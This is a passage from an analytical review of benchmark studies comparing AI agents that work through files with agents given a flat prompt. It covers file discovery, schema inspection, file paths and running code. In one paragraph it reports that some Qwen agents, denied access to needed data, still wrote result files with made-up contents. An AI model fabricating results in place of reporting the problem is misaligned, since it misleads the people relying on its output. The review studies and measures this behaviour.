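Layout has a clearer effect on how much work the agent does. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, arranged OfficeQA Pro's documents in four ways, combining either a single directory or a ten-level tree with descriptive or random file names. With one directory and descriptive names, agents spent an average of 3 to 6 turns per run searching, depending on the model. With the ten-level tree and random names, they spent 7 to 16.

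### How much of a score can be discovery

Discovery can directly cost an agent a task only if it misses a file that would have helped. Let *m* be the share of tasks in which it misses at least one needed file. Let *s*₁ be the share of those tasks that it would have solved with the missing files, and *s*₀ the share that it solves without them. Then

points lost to missed files = *m* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

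Suppose an agent misses a file it needs in 40% of tasks. It solves 10% of those tasks, but would solve 70% if it had all the files. The missed files lower its overall score by 0.4 × 60 = 24 percentage points. If it missed files in only 3% of tasks, they could lower its score by at most 3 points, however hard the tasks were.

In the original bakery workspace, the agent has to do little searching beyond listing the directory once. The same is true of OR-Space, so if the agents could list the directory, discovery probably accounts for only a small part of the 8- and 12-point penalties there. In a data lake, however, *m* can be very large. On LakeQA, even the strongest model Wang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5, opened only a fifth of the needed files.

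The formula leaves out an indirect effect of searching, which is that an agent may find everything but use up its time or context window in the process. In Park and colleagues' experiments on OfficeQA Pro, searches took up 57% to 89% of all turns. In Wijaya and colleagues' experiments on LakeQA, agents are limited to 30 tool calls, so each search leaves one fewer call for analysis.

A large workspace can also require little searching if the model is already familiar with the files. Park and colleagues gave agents a searchable index of the files, which the agents consulted 4.8 times per run on OfficeQA Pro but only 0.2 times on coding benchmarks. The coding benchmarks use public repositories, and the models could often locate the relevant code from memory.

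## Reading the structure of the data

An agent that finds the right file can still misuse it, because it has to work out how the data is laid out before it can write a program to read it. Zhou and colleagues cite this step, schema inspection, as another reason scores are lower with files. A flat prompt makes the step easier because it already includes the column names and values, but the model still has to notice and understand them.

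### What there is to check

The bakery's tables are small and fairly tidy. Larger or older files tend to have more problems, and their names rarely give the problems away:

| What the agent must establish | How the bakery's data could mislead it |
|---|---|
| Columns: what each one contains | `oven_min` means minutes in the oven, but a hasty reader could take it for a minimum |
| Keys: the values that identify an entry and link tables | One table has `cake` and another has `CAKE-01` |
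| Types: number, date or text | A profit of `30 EUR` is text, so a program can't add it up |
| Units | One table uses minutes and the other uses hours |
| Malformed rows | A comma inside a note splits a row into too many columns |

An agent that runs its code will often discover a mistake about a type or a malformed row because the program crashes. Mistakes about units, such as reading the oven's 8 hours as 8 minutes, usually don't cause a crash.

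Agents check these things much as a programmer would. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) describes an agent that explores the files documenting a database, using ordinary commands to list them, show their first lines and search them for a word. (SQL is the standard language for querying databases.) The agent has 30 steps by default to write a compact list of tables, columns, types and sample values for a second agent, which plans the query. The agent in *DualSQL* (2026) also looks at the data itself. It samples real values to check the format of dates and runs trial queries to see whether two tables share any identifiers before combining them.

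But a few sample rows can be misleading. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with deliberately messy data. In its table of US government contracts, the same amount might appear as `1500000`, `$1,500,000`, `1.5M` or "one million five hundred thousand dollars", depending on the row. They also swapped similar characters, such as 0 and O, in the contract numbers, separately in each table. An agent that looks at three rows and writes a rule to fit them will misread many of the others. The schema-summary prompt that García-Carrasco and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it shows only the first three rows.

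Some facts about a table appear only in its documentation. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 505 questions about 17 US national surveys, whose documentation averages about 263,000 tokens. The agent has to use the documentation to work out which column, under an abbreviated name, holds the answer and which survey weight to apply (the number of people in the population that one respondent stands for). GPT-5 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, but only 58.3% when it could no longer search the documentation for exact words. The share of its answers in the required form also fell, from 91.1% to 80.2%, while accuracy among those answers fell only from 76% to 73%. So most of the drop came from answers that were missing or in the wrong form, which is a different problem from picking the wrong column.

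### The failed Build tasks

Zhou and colleagues examined the 28 Build tasks that `gemini-3.1-pro` failed with files. They went through the error messages, measured how far each answer was from the reference and compared the scripts with the business documents. The numbers of tasks below follow from their percentages:

| Cause of failure | Share | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data mapping (connecting the model to the wrong data) | 39.3% | 11 |
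| Invented constraints | 28.6% | 8 |
| Mathematical modelling | 21.4% | 6 |
| Remainder | 10.7% | 3 |

The remaining three are presumably syntax errors, the other category in the paper's chart of failures.

A mistake about the data can be as small as the case of one letter, as in the task IndustryOR_27. The products there are named with Roman numerals, and the parameter file lists the price of product I under the key `unit_price_product_I`. The agent's script loaded the file correctly and followed the naming pattern, but it converted the product names to lower case and so looked for `unit_price_product_i`, which doesn't exist.

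In IndustryOR_9, the script failed before building an optimization model. The numbers it needed were in the first two columns of the parameter file, but another column contained descriptions in plain English, including "If Haus Toys manufactures boats, they will also manufacture airplanes." This text was not in quotation marks, so each comma started a new column. The loading function stopped at line 4, which had five fields instead of the expected four. The benchmark's file is arguably at fault, but real files have such defects too, and a careful agent would have looked at the raw lines or loaded only the two columns it needed.

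A third case has less to do with file formats. IndustryOR_2 describes a plan for training fighter pilots, with 10 jets in the first year, 15 in the second and five pilots per jet, so the reference answer is 5 × (10 + 15) = 125. The agent's script divided the jets between training and combat, maximized the number of combat jets and returned 25. Zhou and colleagues say the agent mapped the training capacity to the wrong quantity and invented an objective. But a model with a flat prompt also has to understand what the numbers are for. Some of the 28 failures may also be due to errors in the problems themselves, since experts found errors in half of the original IndustryOR problems.

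There is no matching audit of the tasks that models failed with flat prompts, so the audit can't show which failures the files caused. This gap is especially awkward because the audited model, `gemini-3.1-pro`, had the same score on Build under both interfaces, failing 28 tasks each time. If the flat prompt had prevented all 11 data-mapping failures, the model must have failed 11 other tasks that it had solved with files. It seems more likely that many of the same failures occurred under both interfaces. An audit of `gpt-4o`, which lost 19 points with files, would have been more informative.

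Research on databases also suggests that models can make mistakes about a database's structure even when the prompt includes a description of it, called the schema. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation on a private industrial database, in which 53.3% of errors came from schema linking, which means matching a question's words to tables and columns. Models invented tables and columns even though the prompt contained the complete schema.

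Cutting the schema down to the relevant parts doesn't necessarily help either. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tested two methods of doing so on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases. One method kept every table the question needed in 91.7% of cases and the other in 87.2%, but neither significantly improved accuracy. For one small model, the method that kept the needed tables more often scored 2.8 points lower than the other.

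### The same schema in files and in a prompt

OR-Space changes the whole interface at once. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) made a much smaller change, to where the model gets its description of the data's structure (the schema). The model had to write an SQL query to answer a question about a retail company's 24-table database. In one condition, the schema was in files, which the agent could read or search by keyword. In the other, the same schema, about 6,000 tokens long, was in the prompt, and the model had no tools.

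McMillan scored each query by comparing the results it returned, *A*, with the correct results, *G*. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of results in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(*A*, *G*) = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A* ∪ *G*|

A query passed if this score was at least 0.9. Suppose the correct result has 20 rows. A query that returns 19 of them and nothing else scores 19/20 = 0.95 and passes. A query that returns all 20 plus three wrong rows scores 20/23 ≈ 0.87 and fails.

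Ten models took part in both conditions. (An eleventh, `claude-opus-4.5`, scored 89.0% with files, but McMillan has no prompt result for it.)

| Model | Files | Prompt | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 77.1% | 69.4% | +7.7 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 85.1% | 81.4% | +3.7 |
| gpt-5.2 | 83.8% | 82.0% | +1.8 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 76.1% | 74.5% | +1.6 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 77.0% | 78.0% | −1.1 |
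| **Average, models from the frontier labs** | **79.8%** | **77.1%** | **+2.7** |
| llama-4-scout | 63.1% | 62.6% | +0.5 |
| kimi-k2 | 75.0% | 74.7% | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.3% | 78.6% | −3.3 |
| llama-4-maverick | 60.9% | 74.8% | −13.9 |
| qwen3-32b | 48.9% | 70.9% | −21.9 |
| **Average, open models** | **64.6%** | **72.3%** | **−7.7** |

On average, the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did slightly better when they had to look up the schema themselves, and the open models did worse. Both averages depend heavily on a few models. The first group's gain falls to 1.5 points without `gpt-5-mini`, and the open models' loss falls to 0.8 points without `qwen3-32b` and `llama-4-maverick`.

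The two large losses are well outside the range of chance. The study's totals imply about 400 attempts per model in each condition, which gives a standard error of roughly 3 points for each difference if the attempts are independent. Apart from those two losses, only `gpt-5-mini`'s gain is more than twice the standard error. The frontier labs' average gain has a *p*-value of 0.029, but the attempts behind it aren't really independent, since they come from the same 100 questions asked in four file formats.

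General weakness doesn't explain which models lost accuracy when the schema was in files. `llama-4-scout` had the lowest score with the schema in the prompt, and its score didn't fall with files. McMillan suspects that some open models have had less training in using tools, which is plausible but untested here. The losses may also depend on the format of the schema. `llama-4-maverick` averaged 74.8% with prompts and scored 71% with Markdown files, but only 51% with JSON files. `qwen3-32b` did badly with files in every format, scoring 54% at best. With files, it solved 92% of the questions that needed one table and 53% of those that needed two. Harder questions lower every model's score, but a drop this steep suggests that it had trouble collecting the structure of several tables piece by piece.

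This experiment comes closer than OR-Space to isolating schema inspection. The agents had tools for searching and reading but apparently none for running queries, so feedback from execution couldn't have offset the extra work of looking things up. However, the experiment covers only part of schema inspection. Both conditions supplied an accurate description of the database, with an overview of the tables, so the agents didn't have to detect mixed units or broken rows. The database also comes from TPC-DS, a public benchmark that the models may have encountered in training.

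The conditions weren't perfectly matched either. McMillan ran each condition once and, where possible, set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in their output, to zero to reduce random variation. The GPT-5 models don't allow that, and the Claude models with files ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which doesn't expose the setting. The 1.6-point gain for `claude-haiku-4.5` therefore combines a change of interface with a change of harness. Effects of one or two points are weak evidence here.

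### Bigger schemas and unfamiliar formats

A schema of 24 tables fits easily into a prompt. At the same length per table, a schema of 10,000 tables would take up about 2.5 million tokens. McMillan tested whether agents could locate the right entries in schemas up to that size when they were stored in files. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 tables in a single file. It remained high at 10,000 tables when the schema was split by subject into files of about 250 tables, with an index, so that the agent could read the index and search one file. The experiment used only Claude models and didn't test whether they could write correct queries for a database that large.

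The file format affected how many tokens agents used to look things up more than it affected their accuracy. One of the four formats was TOON, a compact notation designed to save tokens. Its files were about 25% smaller than those in YAML, a common format for structured text, yet agents used 38% more tokens with it on average. Each line of TOON holds more information, so each search result was longer. Some models also didn't know what to search for, and tried patterns from SQL, JSON and YAML before they found TOON's own keywords. In the worst case, with 1,000 tables, `claude-haiku-4.5` needed 16 searches for something that took it three in YAML. `claude-opus-4.5` never needed more than four tool calls at that size.

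McMillan calls this overhead the "grep tax", after the standard search command. It doesn't arise when the whole schema is in the prompt, because the model doesn't need to search for it. A few examples of TOON searches in the instructions might have reduced it, but McMillan left them out to test what the models could do without help.

### Describing the data to an agent that can look for itself

McMillan's models had a complete schema in both conditions. Ma and colleagues removed it. Their benchmark has 104 questions about 17 datasets, each spread over at least two databases. The agents can query the databases and run Python code. Normally they also get a description of the tables and columns, plus hints about the problems that Ma and colleagues had planted in the data. One hint, for example, explains that two differently named columns identify the same books. Ma and colleagues then took away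 the hints, and after that the description as well. They ran every question five times in each condition:

| Agent | Description and hints | Description only | Neither | Extra tool calls with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% | +3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% | +9.3 |

Removing the hints raised two agents' scores slightly and lowered the third's. Removing the description as well lowered scores by another 1 to 7 points. These losses are small for agents that were no longer given any column names, probably because the agents recovered most of the missing information by querying the databases (see the last column of the table). A model with neither tools nor a description can't do this, so the result is weak evidence of how much a description adds to a task-only prompt.

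Hints can also do harm. One sales dataset comes with a hint that identifiers are corrupted, which matters for some questions but not for the one about which sales agent closed deals fastest. An AI agent had the right answer to that question, read the hint, decided that it must have missed something and changed its answer to a wrong one. Without the hint, it was right in two of five attempts.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On the government contracts, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 scored 34% with all the information, 40% without hints and 0% without the description. On the sales data, GPT-5.5 improved each time it lost information, from 68% to 75% to 82%. Many of the datasets have fewer than five questions, so some of these swings will be noise, but the fall to zero on the government contracts, over 50 attempts, is hard to dismiss as noise.

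Ma and colleagues observe that agents explored the contracts data less without hints. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 made 39 tool calls per attempt instead of 54, and Gemini-3.1-Pro made 23 instead of 49. According to the paper, the agents never discovered the corrupted identifiers and therefore answered wrongly. This may be true of particular questions, but both agents scored slightly better on the whole dataset without the hints. GPT-5.5's score fell from 50% to 38%.

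Ma and colleagues also classified the agents' wrong answers, using GPT-5 as a judge. It attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a bad plan and only 11% to choosing the wrong data. That 11% is much lower than the 39.3% for data mapping in OR-Space, but the categories have different boundaries. Ma and colleagues count a program that searches for "MALE" and also matches "FEMALE" as a faulty implementation. Zhou and colleagues might have treated it as a failure to read the data properly, since they trace the crash in IndustryOR_9 to a wrong assumption about the file's format. The judge also isn't very precise, since a human reviewer agreed with it completely on 20 of 30 cases.

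### Parsed text, original files or both

Many office files aren't tables in plain text. An agent may face a scanned PDF or a spreadsheet full of formulas, and the harness can supply the original, a text version that software has extracted from it, or both. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, compared these three options in the same harness. They used OfficeQA Pro, the questions about Treasury Bulletins, and APEX-Agents, a set of consulting, banking and law tasks with about 166 files each. OfficeQA Pro scores are Pass@1 percentages, and APEX-Agents scores are average marks out of 100:

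| Benchmark | Model | Both | Originals only | Parsed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | GPT-5.4 | 64.7 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9 | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.8 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 43.8 | 43.1 |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.4 Mini | 44.3 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.1 | 41.1 | 32.9 |

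Every model did best with both the originals and the parsed text. On OfficeQA Pro, adding parsed text to the originals raised scores by 8.3 to 12.1 points, a statistically significant gain for all three models. The gain from adding the originals to the parsed text was significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On APEX-Agents, adding the originals to the parsed text helped all three models significantly, while adding parsed text to the originals raised scores by 1 to 4 points, which could be chance.

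One APEX-Agents task shows how parsed text and original files can complement each other. The agent had to filter a 3,000-row survey workbook, and a separate guide explained what the columns meant. With both versions, the agent found the guide by searching the parsed text and then ran its code on the original workbook. With only the originals, it opened the workbook but got the filter wrong. With only the parsed text, it found the guide but had no workbook to run code on.

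The differences partly reflect how easily the agent could find and edit files. Removing the parsed text also removed its search index, which made files harder to find as well as harder to read. Removing the originals prevented the agent from editing the files it was supposed to hand in. Still, every agent in this comparison had a file system, and changing only the form of the files shifted GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA Pro by as much as the average gap between files and flat prompts on OR-Space's Revise-code tasks. On 188 of the 452 APEX-Agents tasks, at least one model scored zero in all three conditions, so the form of the files made no difference to that model's score.

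## Writing code that runs in the directory, and learning from running it

An agent that has found the right tables and understood their columns still has to write a program that opens them, using file paths that work from the directory where the harness runs it. Zhou and colleagues give this requirement as their third reason for lower scores with files. But an agent with files may be able to run its program before submitting it, and the chance to fix mistakes can outweigh the extra work.

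### A correct model with a wrong path

The computer looks up a relative path such as `data/products.csv` starting from the program's working directory, which is usually the folder from which someone launched the program, so the same path can refer to different files. In a path, one dot means the working directory and two dots mean the folder above it.

This matters in OR-Space's Revise tasks, where the workspace contains a program for the old rules. Zhou and colleagues specified that these old programs run from the `src` folder and read their tables from `../data/`. The prompt for the new program tells the model to read data only from `./data/`, which implies that the harness runs it from the top folder of the workspace. If the bakery's workspace were in `/work/bakery`, the paths would work out like this:

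| Program | Working directory | Path in the code | File that Python looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | `/work/bakery/src` | `../data/products.csv` | `/work/bakery/data/products.csv` |
| New program, as instructed | `/work/bakery` | `./data/products.csv` | `/work/bakery/data/products.csv` |
| New program with the old loading code | `/work/bakery` | `../data/products.csv` | `/work/data/products.csv`, which doesn't exist |

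In the last case, one extra dot makes Python stop with an error before it has built the optimization model. The attempt fails even if the decisions, limits and objective are all right.

This might explain some of the failures, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often it happened. Their failure counts have no category for missing files, which would probably come under runtime errors. They do report signs that models copied too much from the old programs. Attempts to import an unavailable module rose from 0.4% of submissions in Build to 2.8% in Revise, and references to undefined names rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. They also seem to have expected trouble with loading code, since they warn models in one prompt "do not blindly copy the original column names". But the same prompt explicitly includes the `./data/` rule, so a capable model should usually follow it.

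Even if the mistake was common, it wouldn't necessarily explain the difference between the interfaces. The flat prompt also includes the old program, so a model could copy the same line from there, unless the model wrote the numbers straight into its script. Build tasks have no old program to copy from, so their lower scores with files must have some other cause.

File-path problems have distorted at least one other comparison. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tests coding agents with and without a software layer. In the main run, the pass rate on tasks without a planted fault was 67 points lower with the layer on. The cause turned out to be folder names that broke the agents' file paths, though a reader who saw only this result could easily have blamed the layer. In a rerun with plain ASCII names (basic letters, digits and punctuation), the difference shrank to 8 points, with an interval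 from −50 to +25. Each model had only six tasks per condition, so the 67-point figure is rough.

### What an agent can learn by running its code

A wrong file path is easy to fix once the error message appears, as it was for the bakery agent. A program that runs but produces bad output takes more attention, because the agent has to open the result and notice, for example, that half the rows are missing.

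Some mistakes produce no warning. In the OR-Space task IndustryOR_18, a textile factory wants to meet its sales targets and fully use its production time with as little overtime as possible. The script from `gemini-3.1-pro` maximized profit instead. The solver reported an optimal value of 255,000, but the reference answer was 5. Running the script would not have produced an error, although a careful agent might have wondered how overtime could be so high. Across all 2,000 Revise submissions in the main experiment, 19.1% ran but gave a wrong value, slightly more than the share that ended in a runtime error. A trial run would directly expose only the runtime errors. The required script also builds the optimization model without solving it, so an agent would need a separate test to see the answer.

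Agents don't always respond sensibly to the errors they do see. *Same Error, Different Recovery* includes tasks in which the agent isn't allowed to access the data it needs. With the software layer off, Qwen3-8B still wrote a result file in 33% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%, and the contents had to be made up. With the layer on, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no result files.

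Running code can be very useful when the agent knows what the right output looks like. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works entirely through terminal commands. (This is a different group from the Lu and colleagues behind DR-DCI.) One of the paper's tests is BenchCAD, where a model sees four views of a mechanical part and writes a program to reproduce its shape. The score is the volume that the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, and a program that doesn't run gets zero. On 212 parts, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.8% when it had to answer in a single turn and 79.0% when it could run its program, look at the result and revise it.

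The model had the same four views in both conditions, so the gain didn't come from extra materials. The agent's first attempt at one heat sink had the right number of fins, but their tops were flat. After rendering it, the agent noticed that each fin showed three top edges in the reference views but only two in its own. It tried several ways of cutting the corners and reached a perfect score after 249 model turns. The harness affects scores here too. OpenAI reports 44.4% for GPT-5.5 in a single turn and 55.8% with the benchmark's standard tools, but doesn't specify which parts it used.

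The bakery agent has no picture of the right answer to compare its output with. Ordinary data work falls in between, since an agent can check whether a table has the right columns and plausible values without knowing exactly what it should contain.

### The mobility study

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this kind of work with 15 tasks based on an urban transport project. The tasks include cleaning a bus timetable, linking cultural sites to their nearest stops and writing a report with figures. The data includes 409 stops, 1,893 timetable entries, 49 sites and city statistics. The researchers planted defects in it, such as duplicate stops and impossible coordinates. They also included the departure time 25:10:00, which looks like an error but is valid in a transit timetable because the service day can continue past midnight. A program decides whether a model's output files pass.

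The experiment used 16 configurations of open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Eleven were versions of Qwen with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and the other five came from different families. Most had their weights compressed to 4 bits to save memory. Each configuration attempted each of the 15 tasks five times with a task-only prompt, five times with a schema-summary prompt and five times with the file system, for a total of 3,600 attempts. Both prompts gave the paths of the input files, and the harness ran the model's script once without showing the model the output. With the file system, the agent had up to 150 tool calls and 90 minutes, but no network access.

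García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate three differences:

schema gain = schema-summary score − task-only score

interaction gain = file-system score − schema-summary score

total gain = file-system score − task-only score = schema gain + interaction gain

The total gain is therefore the interface effect against a task-only prompt, and the interaction gain is the interface effect against a schema-summary prompt. The table gives results for ten of the 4-bit configurations, with pass rates in percent and gains in points:

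| Model | Task-only | Schema summary | File system | Schema gain | Interaction gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10.7 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +6.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 12.0 | 21.3 | 77.3 | +9.3 | +56.0 | +65.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 28.0 | 32.0 | 80.0 | +4.0 | +48.0 | +52.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 62.7 | 77.3 | 98.7 | +14.7 | +21.3 | +36.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 72.0 | 86.7 | 96.0 | +14.7 | +9.3 | +24.0 |
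| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0 | 70.7 | 81.3 | +18.7 | +10.7 | +29.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.7 | 49.3 | 76.0 | +10.7 | +26.7 | +37.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0 | 26.7 | 48.0 | +6.7 | +21.3 | +28.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 18.7 | 38.7 | 34.7 | +20.0 | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 | −2.7 | −4.0 | −6.7 |

The 4B model went from succeeding on about one attempt in eight to more than three in four. The 95% interval for its total gain is wide, from 46.7 to 82.7 points, because García-Carrasco and colleagues treat the 15 tasks rather than the 75 attempts as the independent units. This is sensible because the model attempted each task five times.

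The smallest and oldest models benefited least. Qwen 3.5 2B often produced invalid tool calls or repeated the same action until the harness stopped it. Llama 3.1 8B used the tools well enough to submit in 66 of 75 attempts, but only one submission passed. Many of its files were malformed or lacked required parts.

To estimate average effects across all 16 configurations, García-Carrasco and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

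chance of success = task effect + model effect + *a* × summary + *b* × workspace

Here "summary" equals 1 for attempts with the schema-summary prompt and 0 otherwise, and "workspace" equals 1 for attempts with the file system and 0 otherwise. The summary raised the chance of success by about 10 percentage points over the task-only prompt (estimated *a* = +0.10, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.19), and the file system raised it by about 32 points (estimated *b* = +0.32, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.43). The file system's effect was therefore about 22 points larger than the summary's.

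García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from acting on the files rather than from knowing what the inputs look like. This conclusion fits the small Qwen models much better than some of the others. Qwen 3.6 27B gained 14.7 points from the summary and 9.3 from interaction, although the intervals overlap a lot. Gemma 4 and Mistral Small also gained more from the summary. The interaction gain partly reflects knowledge of the inputs, because an agent with files can read all the rows, not just a sample.

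### Fewer crashes, and what remained

The failure counts for the eight 4-bit Qwen configurations show what changed. Each condition had 600 attempts:

| Failure | Task-only | Schema summary | File system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script crashed | 158 | 146 | 2 |
| Logic error | 116 | 76 | 44 |
| Output in an unreadable format | 16 | 24 | 23 |
| Invalid tool call or endless loop | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Other | 48 | 21 | 15 |
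| **Total** | **338** | **267** | **115** |

Going from the summary to the file system reduced total failures by 152 and crashes by 144. Logic errors fell by 32, but there were 31 new failures in using tools. These are net figures, and a script that no longer crashes can still fail for another reason, but for these models and tasks, most of the interaction gain seems to come from getting programs to run.

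Results for individual tasks vary more. The largest interaction gain was on T08, in which the model converts records of cultural sites into a clean table, removing duplicates and filling in missing names. Across the eleven Qwen configurations, none of the 55 attempts passed with the task-only prompt, six passed with the summary, and 45 passed with the file system. An agent can easily check its work on this task as it goes by opening the original records, running its converter and counting the rows in the result.

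T09 shows the opposite pattern. The model has to match each site to its nearest stop, and the main difficulty is knowing the field names and coordinate order. The summary supplies both and raised the pass rate by 61.8 points. Interaction added another 7.3 points. Across the eight 4-bit configurations, the summary reduced crashes on this task from 23 to one.

T14 asks for a program that validates the output of earlier steps. The pass rate fell from 50.9% with the task-only prompt to 25.5% with the summary, and crashes in the 4-bit group rose from 8 to 16. A plausible reason is that models that knew the field names wrote more specific code, which had more ways to fail and which they couldn't test. Over T14 and the report-writing task T15 together, interaction then raised the pass rate by 49.1 points.

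Interaction lowered the pass rate by 9.1 points on T12, where the model must keep only statistics with values for at least 70% of cases. This was the largest drop on any task, but it amounts to five attempts out of 55. The rule is in the instructions, and models already did well with one reply, so they had little to gain from a trial run.

García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that the gain depends on whether the agent can check its output locally. Their best negative example is T07, which requires a query for Wikidata, an online database. The agents couldn't run the query because they had no network access. They passed 35.0% of attempts with files, compared with 37.5% with the summary. But 9 of their 26 failures were queries with invalid syntax, which a local check could have caught. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and García-Carrasco and colleagues present the idea as an untested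 hypothesis.

An agent can also fail to make an easy check. On T01, which involves selecting useful statistics about cities, all seven remaining failures in the 4-bit group with files were tables with unquoted commas in the labels. Loading the finished table would probably have revealed this defect, which also crashed a script in OR-Space's IndustryOR_9.

### More tokens don't explain the gain

In the 4-bit Qwen group, a typical attempt with files used about 110,000 tokens and 12 calls to the model, compared with about 2,100 tokens and one call for the task-only prompt. Attempts with files also took about three times as long. Perhaps the models with files did better only because they did more computation.

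García-Carrasco and colleagues tested whether token use explained the gain by adding the logarithm of the number of generated tokens to their regression. If it did, the estimated effect of the file system should have shrunk, but it rose from +0.32 to +0.37. The coefficient for tokens was −0.07, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.02, so attempts that generated more text were less likely to succeed on the same task. Agents submit once they have solved the task but tend to keep writing when they are stuck.

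This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that every extra token helps equally. It doesn't show what a model could do with a prompt and the same budget. For example, García-Carrasco and colleagues didn't test having a model write twelve separate answers and choose the best.

### Taking away execution but keeping the files

The mobility study adds reading, running and revising all at once, whereas *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied only the ability to run code. It used 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in public software projects. Agents could always search, read and edit the files. In one condition they could also run programs and tests freely. In another, the prompt prohibited this, and the software needed to run the projects wasn't installed.

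Banning code execution made little difference to the results of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The average difference was 1.25 points, or five bugs in 400 attempts, which is well within the range of chance. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens when it couldn't run code.

The agents edited the right file more than 95% of the time without running anything, so they evidently didn't need execution to locate the bug. When they did run tests, the results often misled them. Between 81% and 100% of the repairs that failed the official tests had passed the agent's own. Only 11% of the failed repairs by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model, passed its own checks, so it usually had evidence that something was wrong but couldn't fix it. It solved 10% of the bugs with or without execution.

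The strong models may have remembered some of these public bugs, which would make testing less necessary. Lin and colleagues included the Qwen model to guard against this because its training data predates SWE-bench Verified, one of the two sets they used. This helps only partly, because Qwen could still have seen the original fixes, which were public before the benchmark existed. Qwen also solves only 10% of the tasks, which makes it a poor test of whether execution helps.

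A SWE-bench agent changes a few lines in a large program that mostly works, with plenty of existing code to imitate. The models in the mobility study, by contrast, were smaller and had to write whole scripts for data with planted defects. Their most common failure with a prompt was a crash, which running the code reveals.

### Files as a place to build tools

Lu and colleagues removed a different part of the file system in their experiments with CUAWright. They used 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work such as editing slides and filing expense claims. GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 27.6% of the tasks under normal conditions and 15.5% when the prompt forbade file operations through terminal commands. Its average score with partial credit fell from 67.9% to 55.5%.

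Lu and colleagues describe this as a ban on checking, creating and editing files by command, but the prompt they print allows the agent to inspect files and forbids only changes. The agent could also still save documents through an application's menus. So the loss mostly reflects what the agent could no longer write, including scripts for its own use. In the normal runs, it saved at least one piece of code in 89 of the 105 tasks. For an expense claim, it wrote one short script to open an email by its subject and another to search a bank account, then used them 13 times in total.

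The 12.1-point difference is a little more than twice its standard error if the two scores come from separate samples, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. (A score of 15.5% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 105, so a few runs may be missing.) Both conditions let the agent act and see the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about how files compare with a flat prompt. But it suggests that a file system can be useful for more than holding the task's materials.

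### Why the two main studies point in opposite directions

Files lowered scores on OR-Space's code tasks and raised them for most models in the mobility study. The two studies compare files with very different prompts:

| | OR-Space | Mobility study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt used for comparison | Full flat prompt | Task-only or schema-summary prompt |
| Data in that prompt | All of it | None, or the layout and a sample |
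| Can the model run code with the prompt? | No | No |
| Can the agent run code with files? | Unclear | Yes |
| Models | Six, mostly large commercial ones | Sixteen small enough for one graphics card |
| Average effect of files | −8 points on Build, −12 on Revise-code | +32 points against task-only, about +22 against the summary |

These differences are enough to explain the opposite signs. OR-Space's agents had to look up information that the flat prompt included, and they may not have had the offsetting benefit of testing their code. The mobility agents could read data missing from the prompts and run their programs.

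In the mobility results, adding only a summary of the data to the prompt reduced the average advantage of files from 32 points to about 22, and a prompt with all the data might reduce it further. Neither study compares a full flat prompt with agents known to run code, so it isn't clear whether the advantage would disappear. BenchCAD suggests that it could remain, since GPT-5.5 gained 35 points from running its programs even though it had all the drawings from the start.

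The answer probably also depends on how much room a model has to improve. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran a much larger hosted model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, once on each task as a reference. It passed all 15 tasks both with files and with the task-only prompt, which included none of the data.

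## The cost of a long flat prompt

With a full flat prompt, the model doesn't have to find files, but it has to read all of them, including those the task doesn't need. For the bakery's four files, this makes almost no difference. For a large software project, the prompt can be expensive, hard for the model to read accurately, or too long for it to accept.

### What fits

The bakery's request and tables come to fewer than 200 tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol, so the bakery's workspace would fill less than a thousandth of even the smallest.

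Tables grow quickly, though. A row such as `bread,30,40,8` takes roughly ten tokens, so

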